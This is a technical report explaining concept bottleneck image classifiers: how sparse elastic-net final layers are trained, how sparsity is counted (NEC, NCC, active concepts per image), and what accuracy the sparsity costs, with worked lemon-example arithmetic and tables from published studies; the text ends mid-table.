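# Sparse Final Layers in Concept-Based Image Classifiers: Do They Make the Models Auditable?

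## What is a concept-based image classifier, and what would an auditor check in it?

A concept-based image classifier is a machine-learning model that assigns images to classes using a list of named properties, called concepts. It first computes a score for each concept, such as "yellow colour" or "citrus fruit", and then computes the class, such as "lemon", from those scores alone. An ordinary image classifier turns the pixels into hundreds or thousands of unnamed numbers and computes the class from those, so a person can learn little from them about why the answer was "lemon".

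Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) gave the design its usual name, the concept bottleneck model (CBM), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. A CBM is a classifier whose prediction depends on the image only through the concept scores. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 100 papers on CBMs, about four fifths of them from 2024 and 2025.

### Backbone, concept layer and head

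Most current CBMs for images have the same three parts, and Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024) give the standard notation for them in *VLG-CBM*. The first, the backbone, is a pretrained neural network that turns an image into a vector $z$ of $d$ numbers, called features. In ResNet-50, a widely used image network, $d$ is 2,048. Developers usually freeze the backbone, meaning they keep its weights fixed while training the other parts.

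The concept layer turns the features into $k$ scores, one for each named concept:

$g(z) = W_c z$

Here $W_c$ is a table of weights with $k$ rows and $d$ columns. The head then turns the concept scores into class scores:

class scores $= W_F\, g(z) + b$

The table $W_F$ has one row per class and one column per concept, and $b$ holds one constant per class, the bias. The model predicts the class with the highest score. The head is dense if nearly every entry of $W_F$ is nonzero. Developers can also train the head to be sparse, meaning that most entries are exactly zero.

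Not every CBM has a linear head. Koh and colleagues used a single linear layer as the head of their bird classifier, but a small three-layer network as the head of their model for grading knee x-rays. The linear head has since become the usual choice because a person can read its weights.

Since both layers are linear, multiplying $W_F$ by $W_c$ gives a single matrix that maps backbone features directly to class scores. A CBM of this kind therefore cannot compute anything that a plain linear classifier on the same backbone could not. The concept layer adds names for the intermediate scores, which are useful only if they describe those scores accurately and a person can understand the weights attached to them.

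### Where the concept names come from

Around 2009, before concept-based classifiers had that name, computer-vision researchers were building classifiers for animals and faces that relied on hand-chosen attributes. Neural networks trained directly from pixels to classes soon became more accurate than these systems, and attributes remained in use mainly where there were very few training images.

Koh and colleagues revived the approach for ordinary classification, using concepts that people had annotated. Their bird classifier used 112 attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape, and their x-ray model used 10 clinical variables, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. Because the bird annotations were noisy, the team replaced them with a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows in the data had black wings, every crow got the label "black wings", even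 in training photographs where the wings were out of view. The x-ray labels describe the individual image.

This kind of annotation is expensive, and most image collections have none. *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou, 2022) describes two ways to avoid annotating them. The first takes 170 concepts from a separate annotated collection. For each concept, it uses 50 pairs of images, one showing the concept and one not, to find the direction in the backbone's feature space that separates the two. The second uses CLIP, a pretrained model that maps images and text into the same vector space, so the dot product of an image's vector and a phrase's vector measures how well they match. A concept then needs only a phrase and no example images. The paper takes its phrases from ConceptNet, a public database of everyday facts, which gave 206 concepts for a ten-class task and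 527 for a hundred-class one.

Language models then removed the limit set by the database. For *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3 for the most important features for recognising each class, the things commonly seen around it and the broader categories it belongs to. The features listed for "goldfish" included a bright orange colour and a long, flowing tail. They filtered out long phrases, near-duplicates and near-copies of the class names, then trained the concept layer so that each concept's scores across the training images rose and fell with CLIP's scores for the same phrase. They dropped concepts whose scores still matched CLIP's poorly on held-out images.

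Each class adds its own phrases, so vocabularies grew with the number of classes. The model that Oikarinen and colleagues built for the thousand classes of ImageNet has 4,505 concepts. In *Language in a Bottle*, Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022) kept 50 GPT-3 phrases per class by default, or 10,000 concepts for 200 bird species and 50,000 for ImageNet. In *Clarity*, Panousis and Marcos (2026) think this growth makes models less interpretable, because a bottleneck with thousands of concepts is hard to investigate.

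A more recent approach derives concepts from the backbone's features. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, object that a language model may propose concepts that no photograph can show, such as "warm to the touch" for skin lesions. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses the backbone's features as a larger set of units, only a few of which are active at once. They asked GPT-4.1 to name each unit from images that activate it strongly and images that do not. GPT-4.1 then marked each concept as present or absent in up to 1,000 images, and they trained the concept layer on these labels. The vocabularies are somewhat smaller for large tasks (2,648 concepts for ImageNet) but still far too long to read casually.

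Nearly all of this work uses the same few image datasets. The concept counts below come from Oikarinen and colleagues, except those for skin lesions, which come from De Santis and colleagues. The last column is the number of concepts multiplied by the number of classes.

| Test set | What the classes are | Training images | Concepts | Weights in a dense head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 kinds of everyday object and animal, in very small pictures | 50,000 | 128 | 1,280 |
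| CIFAR-100 | 100 finer classes, in pictures of the same kind | 50,000 | 824 | 82,400 |
| CUB | 200 bird species | about 5,900 | 211 | 42,200 |
| Places365 | 365 kinds of scene, such as "mountain" or "ice cream parlor" | 1 to 2 million | 2,202 | 803,730 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 general classes | about 1.3 million | 4,505 | 4,505,000 |
| ISIC2018 | 7 types of pigmented skin lesion | about 10,000 | 73 | 511 |

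### How a concept contributes to a class score

Because the head only multiplies and adds, each class score is exactly the sum of the concepts' contributions and the bias. A concept's contribution is its score on the image times its weight for the class. Oikarinen and colleagues first standardise the scores so that each concept has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over the training images. A score of 2.0 then means two standard deviations above the training average, and a score of 0 means an average amount of the concept rather than none of it.

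Take an invented head with six concepts and one photograph of a lemon. For the class "lemon" the arithmetic might run as follows.

| Concept | Weight for "lemon" | Standardised score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| yellow colour | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| citrus fruit | 0.7 | 1.5 | 1.05 |
| lime | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| orange colour | −0.5 | −1.0 | 0.5 |
| leaf | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| bowl | 0.05 | −0.4 | −0.02 |

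The contributions sum to 3.55, and adding the bias gives the class score. The numbers are made up, but the pattern resembles one in Oikarinen and colleagues' ImageNet model. There, the concept "citrus fruit" has large weights for both "orange" and "lemon", while orange colours raise the score for "orange", and yellow colours and limes raise the score for "lemon".

The row for orange colour is easy to misread. Its weight is negative, so an image with more orange than average loses points for "lemon". This image has less orange than average, so its score is also negative, and multiplying the two negatives adds 0.5 to the lemon score. Charts of single decisions usually label such a term "NOT orange colour". Oikarinen and colleagues show a real case in which a CUB model classified a red-headed woodpecker. The concept "a red head" contributed most, and the low score for "a rosy breast" also raised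 the class score. In diagrams of the weights alone, however, "NOT" marks a negative weight, regardless of the image.

A large contribution does not always decide the outcome, because the prediction depends on the differences between class scores. If "citrus fruit" also had a weight of 0.7 for "orange", it would add 1.05 to both class scores and would not help distinguish the two classes, although it would still help rule out "tennis ball".

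### What "auditable" means

Papers on sparse CBMs tend to support their claims of interpretability with accuracy figures, a measure of sparsity and some example pictures. Panousis and Marcos complain that such papers often don't assess the actual effect on interpretability. This report uses a stricter standard and calls a classifier auditable if a person with its weights and scores can list what a class depends on, account for nearly all of a single decision, and predict what a change to a weight will do.

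To list what a class depends on, an auditor reads one row of $W_F$. For the invented lemon class, that row has six entries, and an auditor would easily notice if one of them were "supermarket label". The list applies to every image the model processes, so it is the natural place to look for a dependence that should not exist, but it has to be complete. The published diagram of the "orange" and "lemon" weights leaves out those with an absolute value below 0.05, while the largest weights usually lie between 0.5 and 1. Leaving out a few small weights is harmless, but if there are several thousand, their sum may matter more than any weight shown.

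To check a single decision, an auditor looks at the contributions instead. In the lemon example, the absolute contributions add up to 3.59. Yellow colour, citrus fruit and orange colour make up 93% of that total, and adding lime raises the share to 99%, so an auditor who has looked at these four concepts has seen nearly the whole decision. The total uses absolute values because contributions can cancel. Leaf and bowl sum to zero, for example, although both affected the score. Explanation charts commonly show the top few concepts and combine the others into a bar labelled "sum of other features". Srivastava and colleagues point out that this bar is often long in earlier CBMs and that users cannot in practice inspect the concepts in it. They treat about five concepts per class as a number that a person can check without much effort.

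The effect of changing a weight is easy to predict for one image, because the class score changes by the change in weight times the concept's score. Setting the weight of "lime" to zero lowers the lemon score in the example from 3.55 to 3.35. The same edit would lower the lemon score by 1.2 for a picture of a lemon among limes with a lime score of 3.0, and raise it by 0.2 for a picture with a lime score of −0.5. But the effect on accuracy depends on how the scores are spread over all the images the model will classify. Oikarinen and colleagues, who edited weights by hand in their ImageNet model, call the effect on other predictions hard to understand and advise checking every edit on validation data.

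A user can also overwrite one concept's score for one image, which Koh and colleagues call an intervention. Unlike changing a weight, this leaves the model as it was. A radiologist who judges that a supposed bone spur is an artefact can set the bone-spur score to its correct value and see whether the predicted severity changes. The result describes only the model, and Koh and colleagues stress that it does not show whether removing a bone spur from a real knee would change the disease.

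### The part that stays closed

All these tasks concern the head, whose inputs come from the concept layer. An auditor can check every weight in $W_F$ without learning whether the score called "yellow colour" measures yellow. De Santis and colleagues give an example of this problem in a skin-lesion image that their model misclassified as basal cell carcinoma. The concept "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests" had a high score although the image did not show them. Setting that score to zero changed the prediction to the correct class. A reader could identify the faulty concept from the explanation, but could not learn from the head why the concept layer had produced the score.

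Although $W_c$ is a linear layer like the head, reading it does not help much, because each of its rows in the ImageNet model combines 2,048 unnamed backbone features. Oikarinen and colleagues describe the network up to the concept layer as mostly a black box. De Santis and colleagues say that all CBMs are limited by the lack of a systematic way to tell whether a concept was learned as intended or through a correlated cue. The concept scores may also carry class information unrelated to their names, a problem known as leakage.

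An auditor therefore has to test the concept layer by comparing its scores with what the images show. Koh and colleagues did this with held-out images and found an average concept error of about 3% on CUB. They cautioned that if the held-out images contain the same spurious correlation as the training images, a concept can pass the test for the wrong reason. CBMs without human annotation have no human labels to test against, so De Santis and colleagues compared their concept scores with labels from GPT-4.1. They note that good agreement shows only that the concepts are consistent and learnable, not that the model has learned what the concept names describe.

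## How is the final layer made to use few concepts, and how is "few" counted?

An auditor can read a row of head weights only if the row is short. In the ImageNet model that Oikarinen and colleagues built, a dense head would give every class 4,505 weights. Developers shorten the rows by adding a penalty for nonzero weights to the head's training objective. *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (Wong, Santurkar and Mądry, 2021) showed how to do this for large image networks. Its heads took the backbone's unnamed features as input, and builders of CBMs have since applied the same method to concept scores.

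### The elastic-net penalty

By the time developers train the head, each of the $N$ training images is just a list of standardised concept scores with a class label. Training looks for the weights and biases that minimise

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathrm{CE}_i \;+\; \lambda\left[\frac{1-\alpha}{2}\sum_{c,j} w_{cj}^2 \;+\; \alpha\sum_{c,j} |w_{cj}|\right]$$

Here $\mathrm{CE}_i$ is the cross-entropy on image $i$, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. The weight of concept $j$ for class $c$ is $w_{cj}$, an entry of $W_F$. The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, divides the penalty between the squares of the weights and their absolute values, a mixture called the elastic net. Oikarinen and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.99, and most later CBMs use the same value, so nearly all of the penalty falls on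 absolute values. The penalty excludes the biases.

Standardising the scores matters because a concept whose scores span a wider range would otherwise need a smaller weight to have the same effect, and so would incur a smaller penalty than an equally useful concept.

The two parts of the penalty act differently on small weights. The squared part pulls a weight towards zero with a force proportional to the weight, so the pull fades as the weight shrinks and never quite finishes the job. The absolute-value part pulls with the same force however small the weight is. Each training step first moves a weight in the direction that lowers the cross-entropy and then applies both pulls at once:

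$$w \leftarrow \frac{\mathrm{sign}(w)\,\max(|w|-\eta\lambda\alpha,\;0)}{1+\eta\lambda(1-\alpha)}$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. With $\eta = 0.1$, $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.99$, the amount subtracted is 0.0495 and the divisor is 1.0005. A weight of 0.04 is smaller than the amount subtracted and becomes exactly 0, while a weight of 0.30 becomes about 0.25. If the whole penalty fell on the squares ($\alpha = 0$), the same step would turn 0.04 into 0.038 and 0.30 into 0.286, and no number of repetitions would bring either to zero.

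The "max" in the formula stops the weight at zero. An ordinary gradient step would instead subtract 0.0495 from 0.04, overshoot to −0.0095, and jump back to 0.04 at the next step. Wong and colleagues mention that the standard optimisers in PyTorch and TensorFlow, the usual deep-learning libraries, handle the kink of the absolute value at zero badly, so developers have to lower the step size gradually until the weights settle.

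A later update can move a weight away from zero again, but only if the gradient step, $\eta$ times the slope of the average cross-entropy at that point, is larger than the subtraction, $\eta\lambda\alpha$. The step size $\eta$ cancels, so a concept enters a class's row only if a small weight on it would lower the average cross-entropy at a rate greater than $\lambda\alpha$.

When all the weights are zero and the biases alone match the class frequencies, this rate is the class's share of the training images multiplied by the concept's average standardised score on that class's images. Suppose that lemons are one of ten equally common classes and that lemon photographs average 2.0 on "yellow colour". The rate is then 0.1 × 2.0 = 0.2, and "yellow colour" gets a non-zero weight in the lemon row once $\lambda$ falls below about 0.20. (The value of 0.5 used above keeps the arithmetic simple, but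 it would leave every weight in this head at zero.) With that weight in place, the model makes smaller errors on lemons, and adding another concept that mostly repeats the information in "yellow colour" helps less.

Rare classes tend to receive shorter rows because of the factor for class share. All classes face the same $\lambda$, but a weight for a rare class improves the prediction of only a few images. De Santis and colleagues found that their skin-lesion model had learned a richer set of concepts for melanocytic nevus, a common mole, than for dermatofibroma, and suggested class imbalance as the reason. Short rows are therefore harder for an auditor to interpret, because they may reflect a lack of training images rather than a simple class.

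The penalty also affects how weight is split between near-duplicate concepts. Suppose two concepts have identical scores on every image and the class needs a total weight of 0.6 on them. The absolute values sum to 0.6 whether one concept takes all the weight or each takes half. Half the sum of squares, however, is 0.18 if one concept takes it all and 0.09 if they split it equally, so the squared part of the penalty is lower when the weight is shared. Wong and colleagues give this as one reason for keeping a squared part, since strongly correlated features then tend to enter together. At $\alpha = 0.99$ the effect is slight because the squared part is multiplied by only 0.01, and a small difference in usefulness between two merely similar concepts can leave one of them at zero. A zero weight is therefore weak evidence that a concept is unrelated to the class, because a near-synonym may have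 taken its place.

### From a strong penalty to a weak one

Nobody knows in advance which $\lambda$ gives 5 or 30 concepts per class, so the usual approach is to fit the head many times, starting with a penalty so strong that every weight is zero and weakening it step by step. The resulting series of heads is called a regularisation path. Wong and colleagues compute the first $\lambda$ from the data as the largest entry rate of any concept for any class, divided by $\alpha$. They use 100 values, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale down to a thousandth of the first, so each is about 7% lower than the one before. Each fit starts from the weights found at the previous value, which saves most of the computation.

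The existing software for computing such paths, glmnet, adjusts one weight at a time and cannot easily use a graphics card's parallel hardware. Wong and colleagues replaced it with a solver called GLM-SAGA, which processes images in batches. The solver records each image's most recent contribution to the gradient, the direction in which the weights should move. Comparing new contributions with the recorded ones removes much of the noise from using only one batch at a time, so the solver can converge with a fixed step size. After each move, it applies the shrinking step given above.

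With 1,000 classes and 2,048 features, storing a full gradient for each ImageNet image would take far too much memory. But for a linear head, the gradient is the error on each class multiplied by the features, which are already in memory, so the solver only needs to store one number per class for each image.

In a test on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, with 2,048 backbone features, GLM-SAGA computed a path of 100 heads in 33 minutes. The older package took 776 minutes, but it ran on a six-core processor while GLM-SAGA ran on a graphics card, so the comparison is of both software and hardware. With only 1,000 images, the older package took 2 minutes and GLM-SAGA took 9. The full ImageNet path took GLM-SAGA about six hours.

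For a given $\lambda$, the elastic-net problem has a single best solution, so two developers who start from the same concept scores should arrive at the same sparse head, apart from small numerical differences. The data, the concept scores and the chosen $\lambda$ determine the list of concepts for each class, and an auditor can recompute it. Training a neural network with several layers is not guaranteed to have a single best solution.

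The path also shows the order in which concepts enter. Wong and colleagues treat this order as a rough ranking of usefulness, and in the image classes they inspected, features that entered early seemed to match the class better than later ones. A concept's rank depends on which concepts entered before it, because of the near-duplicates described above.

Researchers still have to choose one head from the path, and they do it in two ways. Wong and colleagues limit the loss in accuracy. They take the sparsest head whose validation accuracy is within 5% of the best on the path, then count the features it uses. CBM researchers usually fix the number of concepts and report the resulting accuracy. Oikarinen and colleagues chose $\lambda$ so that each model had 25 to 35 nonzero weights per class, because they judged that decisions were still interpretable and accuracy still good at that level. Srivastava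 and colleagues argued for 5 per class. On ImageNet, 30 per class means about 30,000 nonzero weights in the whole head and 5 per class means 5,000, compared with 4.5 million in a dense head. Both numbers rest on a judgement of how much a reader can take in, and their effect on accuracy is a separate question.

A path rarely contains a head with exactly the target average of nonzero weights per class, so Srivastava and colleagues take the closest head and set its smallest nonzero weights to zero until it meets the target. For 200 bird species and a target of 5, the head should have 1,000 nonzero weights. If the closest head had 1,040, they would set the 40 smallest to zero.

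This last trim is a minor correction to a head that training has already made sparse. Cutting a dense head down to its largest weights is much cruder, because training has fitted its thousands of small weights jointly. Wong and colleagues considered the pruning methods for compressing neural networks but rejected them for this purpose, since statistics already had better-founded ways to fit a sparse linear model directly.

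### Counting weights

Before Srivastava and colleagues, papers on sparse CBMs reported sparsity in different ways or hardly at all, which made their accuracies difficult to compare. Srivastava and colleagues proposed a single figure, the number of effective concepts (NEC), partly also as a control on leakage. It is the average number of nonzero head weights per class:

$$\mathrm{NEC} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathbf{1}\left[w_{cj}\neq 0\right]$$

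where $C$ is the number of classes and the bracketed term is 1 for a nonzero weight and 0 otherwise. The invented lemon class has six nonzero weights and so adds 6 to the sum. If the only other class in the head were "orange", with four, the NEC would be 5.

In a dense head every class uses every concept, so the NEC equals the vocabulary size. The measure therefore also works for models that limit the vocabulary instead of the weights. Srivastava and colleagues compare their own model with one of these, LM4CV, which picks a small set of concepts and puts a dense head on top. To reach an NEC of 5, LM4CV has to describe all thousand ImageNet classes with the same five concepts. A sparse head with the same NEC can use a different set of five for each class.

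NEC depends only on the weights, so an auditor can compute it without running the model on any images. But it counts the weight of 0.05 on "bowl" the same as the weight of 0.9 on "yellow colour", and because it is an average, some classes can have far more than 5 concepts if others have fewer.

De Santis and colleagues raise a different objection, that limiting the weights per class also limits how many concepts the model can use, and that this limit becomes tighter as the number of classes falls. With three classes, an NEC of 5 allows at most 15 concepts in the whole model, and a two-class model with a single output can use at most 5. Their own skin-lesion model has 73 concepts and seven classes, so an NEC of 5 would leave at least 38 concepts unused.

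Five concepts can also be too few for a class whose images vary widely. ImageNet puts photographs of a peeled pineapple and a pineapple growing in a field in the same class, though they have little in common. De Santis and colleagues argue that such a class needs a long list of concepts, even though any one photograph needs only a few of them.

### Counting contributions

They therefore count concepts in the decision instead of in the weights. For each image and class, their measure sorts the absolute contributions from largest to smallest and counts how many it takes to reach a fixed share $\tau$ of the total. The number of contributing concepts (NCC) is the average of these counts over all images and classes. If $u_{(s)}$ is the $s$-th largest absolute contribution to class $c$ on image $i$, then

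$$\mathrm{NCC}_\tau = \frac{1}{N\,C}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\min\left\{m:\ \sum_{s=1}^{m}u_{(s)}\ \ge\ \tau\sum_{s=1}^{k}u_{(s)}\right\}$$

De Santis and colleagues use $\tau = 0.95$. For the lemon photograph, this puts the threshold at 3.41 out of a total of 3.59. The three largest contributions sum to 3.35, so a fourth is needed to reach the threshold. The count for this image and class is therefore 4, compared with 6 for the weights.

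The count depends on the coverage level chosen. The lemon decision needs only yellow colour at 50% coverage, three concepts at 80%, and all six at 100%. Two papers that report "concepts per decision" at different coverage levels are therefore reporting different quantities.

A concept with zero weight contributes nothing, so the count for a class cannot exceed the number of its nonzero weights. A model with an NEC of 5 thus has an NCC of at most 5. A model with a low NCC can still have a high NEC, and De Santis and colleagues designed NCC to allow this. For example, a pineapple class may have 40 nonzero weights as long as most of them contribute almost nothing on any given photograph. To reach a target NCC, De Santis and colleagues vary $\lambda$ along the path, as Srivastava and colleagues do for NEC.

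This trade-off keeps explanations of single decisions short for an auditor, but it lengthens the list of concepts a class can depend on. When De Santis and colleagues draw the weights of their models at an NCC of 5, they omit those with an absolute value of 0.1 or less to keep the diagrams legible.

NCC also averages over every class, including implausible ones. For a photograph of a lemon, the scores for "modem" and "ostrich" count as much as the score for "lemon", so in a thousand-class model the predicted class gets a thousandth of the weight. De Santis and colleagues note that one can also average over predicted classes only, which is closer to what a person checking a decision would want to know.

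An explanation with 95% coverage does not always determine the prediction, because the prediction depends on the differences between class scores. The concepts left out of the lemon explanation can contribute as much as 0.18 in total. If "orange" scored only 0.10 less than "lemon" on the same photograph, those concepts could determine which of the two the model predicts.

The count also depends on the zero point of each concept's scores. If the model measured orange colour from −1.0 instead of from the training average, this photograph's score would be 0 and orange colour would contribute nothing. The bias for "lemon" would rise by 0.5 to compensate. Every prediction would stay the same, but the lemon count would drop from 4 to 3. NCC can be meaningfully compared between models only if all of them standardise their scores in the same way, which De Santis and colleagues do before they fit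 the head.

### Limits per class, per image and over the whole vocabulary

An elastic-net head limits the number of concepts used for each class, but Schrodi, Schur and colleagues (2024) observed in *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* that this does not lead to few concepts across all classes. Different classes use different concepts, and nearly all concept scores are nonzero on every image, even for concepts the image does not show. They count a concept as active on an image if its score is nonzero and at least one class gives it a nonzero weight. By this definition, the ImageNet model of Oikarinen and colleagues used an average of 4,238 concepts per image, or 94% of its concepts.

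Many concepts can still be active per image when each class has few weights. In a later version of the work, *Selective Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts*, Schrodi, Schur and colleagues (2025) applied the same count to the model of Srivastava and colleagues with an NEC of 5 and found about 3,019 active concepts per ImageNet image. Five weights for each of 1,000 classes make 5,000 weights, or fewer than two per concept on average, so most concepts serve only one or two classes and the classes share few concepts.

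How much this matters depends on what the auditor wants to know. To see why the model classified a photograph as "lemon" rather than "orange", the auditor needs to read only two rows, which together contain about ten concepts at an NEC of 5. To confirm that "lemon" beat all 999 alternatives, or to explain the model's stated probability of 90%, the auditor needs every class score and therefore every active concept. The figure of 3,019 is accurate for those questions, but few people inspecting a single error would ask them.

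The head could remove a concept altogether by giving it zero weight in every class. That would remove it for all images, though, including those in which it is the deciding feature. Schrodi and colleagues instead put a gate between the concept layer and the head, which sets most scores to zero and chooses which ones separately for each image. They tried three kinds:

- The ReLU gate subtracts a learned offset from each score and replaces negative results with zero. A penalty on the surviving scores keeps their number down.
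- The JumpReLU gate sets a score to zero if it is at or below a learned threshold and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Its penalty acts on the number of surviving scores.
- The top-k gate subtracts learned offsets, keeps the $k$ largest results and sets the rest to zero. It needs no penalty, because $k$ fixes the number directly.

For the lemon photograph, the gates would output the following scores if the first two used an offset or threshold of 0.3 and the last used $k = 2$ with no offset.

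| Concept | Original score | ReLU | JumpReLU | Top-k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yellow colour | 2.0 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| citrus fruit | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| lime | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| orange colour | −1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| leaf | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| bowl | −0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lemon score before bias | 3.55 | 2.45 | 3.05 | 2.85 |

In a real model, the weights would differ between columns because Schrodi and colleagues train the gate and the head together. The head stays linear and keeps its elastic-net penalty.

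All three gates remove the "NOT orange colour" term from the example. Because the learned offsets cannot be negative, the ReLU and JumpReLU gates remove every concept that is below its average, so the head can no longer treat a missing property as evidence. This makes explanations easier to read. Srivastava and colleagues complained that earlier models often explain a decision by what the image lacks, which tells a user little. But ignoring missing properties also discards evidence that is sometimes useful, as when the lack of a crest separates one bird from another.

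Gates also limit which images an edit affects. If someone changes the weight between the concept "lime" and the class "lemon", the lemon score changes only on images where the lime score passes the gate, whereas in an ungated model it changes on almost every image.

These counts by Schrodi and colleagues show that a gate steeply reduces the average number of active concepts per ImageNet image. The ReLU figure comes from their 2024 version, and the other figures for their own model come from 2025. All four versions start from 3,000 concepts.

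| Model | Limit on weights | Gate | Active concepts per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oikarinen and colleagues | 25–35 per class | none | 4,238 |
| Srivastava and colleagues | 5 per class | none | 3,019 |
| Schrodi and colleagues | elastic net | none | 3,000 |
| Schrodi and colleagues | elastic net | learned on–off switches | 1,996 |
| Schrodi and colleagues | elastic net | top-k | 42 |
| Schrodi and colleagues | elastic net | ReLU | 21 |

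The learned on–off switches come from earlier work by Panousis and others. In *Clarity*, Panousis and Marcos compare several gates of their own: one with a penalty on the absolute values of the scores (l1), one with a penalty on the number of nonzero scores (l0), and one that learns a probability of switching each concept on (a Bernoulli gate). Judging by the table, a gate alone does little to ensure that few concepts are used, since the on–off switches still keep two thirds of them. The strength of the penalty, or the choice of $k$, determines how many are kept.

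The reduction also varies with the task. On CUB, the ReLU gate left 81 of 200 concepts active per image, a far larger share than on ImageNet. These counts cover all classes, while NCC counts the concepts that contribute to one class score, so 42 active concepts is not comparable with an NCC of 5.

Sparsity can also lead a model to rely too much on a single concept, as Schrodi and colleagues found in early experiments. They countered this with dropout, which switches off concepts at random during training and forces the model to spread its decision over more of them. A shorter explanation is easier to read, but a model that depends on one concept fails whenever that concept's score is wrong.

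A gate reduces the number of concepts an auditor has to read for each image, but not the size of the vocabulary. An auditor who wants to check whether each concept score measures the concept it is named after still has 3,000 scores to test. Only a limit on the whole vocabulary reduces that number.

One way to set such a limit is to choose the concepts before training the head. *Selective Concept Models* (2023) starts from human-annotated concepts and looks for the $k$ concepts that together have the most mutual information with the class labels, meaning that knowing them most reduces uncertainty about the class. One of its search procedures begins with an empty set and repeatedly adds the concept that raises this information most. Because the measure applies to the whole set, it accounts for overlap between concepts. A bird's belly colour and wing colour may each be informative, but they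 usually match, so the second adds little once the first is included. *Take 5* (2023), which works with unnamed backbone features, combines this kind of limit with a sparse head. It selects a diverse subset of features, fits the head to them with GLM-SAGA, and then adjusts the features to suit the head.

The most recent design makes the vocabulary small and also lets the number of concepts vary with the image. Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *AnyBottle*, start with a large pool of unnamed concepts from a sparse autoencoder and an ordinary classifier, the teacher, trained on the same frozen backbone. They add concepts to the model one at a time:

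1. They fit the teacher's outputs as well as possible with a linear combination of the concepts chosen so far. What remains unexplained is the residual.
2. They take the images with the largest residuals and find the regions that matter to the teacher's output but not to the current model's.
3. From the concepts that are strongly active in those regions, they add the one whose scores across all images best match the residual.

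The process stops when the model's accuracy is close enough to the teacher's, or when further concepts no longer help. Stammer and colleagues then run a final round of training, cutting the ordered list of concepts at a random point in each step so that the head learns to predict whether it has the first 3 concepts or the first 30. When the finished model classifies an image, it can add concepts in order and stop once its confidence in one class passes a threshold, so it uses fewer concepts for easy images than for hard ones.

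The selected vocabulary has a few dozen concepts, and Stammer and colleagues argue that a person can feasibly check a few dozen names but not thousands. Their largest image task has only 102 classes, all kinds of flower, and the others have 7 to 20, so the results don't show how long the list would be for the thousand classes of ImageNet. Stopping early is also risky, because a model that is confident after four concepts doesn't use a fifth that might have changed its answer.

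## How much accuracy does a sparse final layer cost?

A CBM with a sparse head can lose accuracy in two places. The concept layer may drop information that the backbone's features contained, and the head may give zero weight to concepts that would have helped. Most papers report only the combined loss, measured as the accuracy gap between the finished model and an ordinary classifier on the same backbone, usually called the black box. Separating the two losses requires a third model with the concept layer and a dense head. The concept layer accounts for the gap between the black box and this third model, and sparsity accounts for the rest.

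### Thirty concepts per class

Oikarinen and colleagues published all three accuracies for their model, Label-free CBM, in 2023. The model's sparse heads have 25 to 35 nonzero weights per class. The table gives accuracies in percent and drops in accuracy in percentage points.

| Test set | Black box | CBM, dense head | CBM, sparse head | Cost of concepts | Cost of sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
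| CIFAR-10 | 88.80 | 87.50 | 86.40 | 1.30 | 1.10 |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.10 | 67.93 | 65.13 | 2.17 | 2.80 |
| CUB | 76.70 | 74.25 | 74.31 | 2.45 | −0.06 |
| Places365 | 48.56 | 48.25 | 43.68 | 0.31 | 4.57 |
| ImageNet | 76.13 | 74.09 | 71.95 | 2.04 | 2.14 |

The total loss is between 2.4 and 5.0 points on every dataset, but the share caused by sparsity varies. Sparsity causes nearly all of the loss on Places365, about half on ImageNet, and none on CUB. The sparse CUB accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.29 over three training runs, so a difference of 0.06 is too small to be meaningful. The accuracy losses from using concepts are least certain in the two CIFAR rows, because Oikarinen and colleagues copied those black-box figures from earlier work instead of rerunning the models.

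They attribute the CUB result to overfitting. A dense head for the 200 bird species has 42,200 weights, but the training set has only about 30 photographs per species, so many of the small weights fit chance patterns in those photographs. Removing these weights doesn't reduce accuracy on new photographs. ImageNet has about 1,300 training images per class, enough for a dense head to learn small weights that improve accuracy.

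The small accuracy loss from the concept layer on Places365 is weaker evidence for the concepts than it looks. The model has more concepts (2,202) than its backbone has features (2,048), so a dense head can usually undo the concept layer and recover any linear classifier the features support, whether or not the concept names fit. The same is true for ImageNet, with 4,505 concepts, so the two points lost there probably have another cause, such as fitting a new head to a backbone that was trained together with its original final layer. On CUB, the 211 concept scores cannot hold all the information in the backbone's 512 features, so the concept layer itself probably loses some accuracy.

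### Named concepts against unnamed features

The accuracy lost to sparsity also depends on the final layer's inputs. Oikarinen and colleagues fitted sparse final layers directly to the backbone's unnamed features, as Wong and colleagues had done, with the same 25 to 35 weights per class.

| Test set | Backbone's training data | Black box | Sparse head on unnamed features | Sparse head on concepts |
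|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | images with captions (CLIP) | 88.80 | 82.96 | 86.40 |
| CIFAR-100 | images with captions (CLIP) | 70.10 | 58.34 | 65.13 |
| CUB | CUB | 76.70 | 75.96 | 74.31 |
| Places365 | ImageNet | 48.56 | 38.46 | 43.68 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet | 76.13 | 74.35 | 71.95 |

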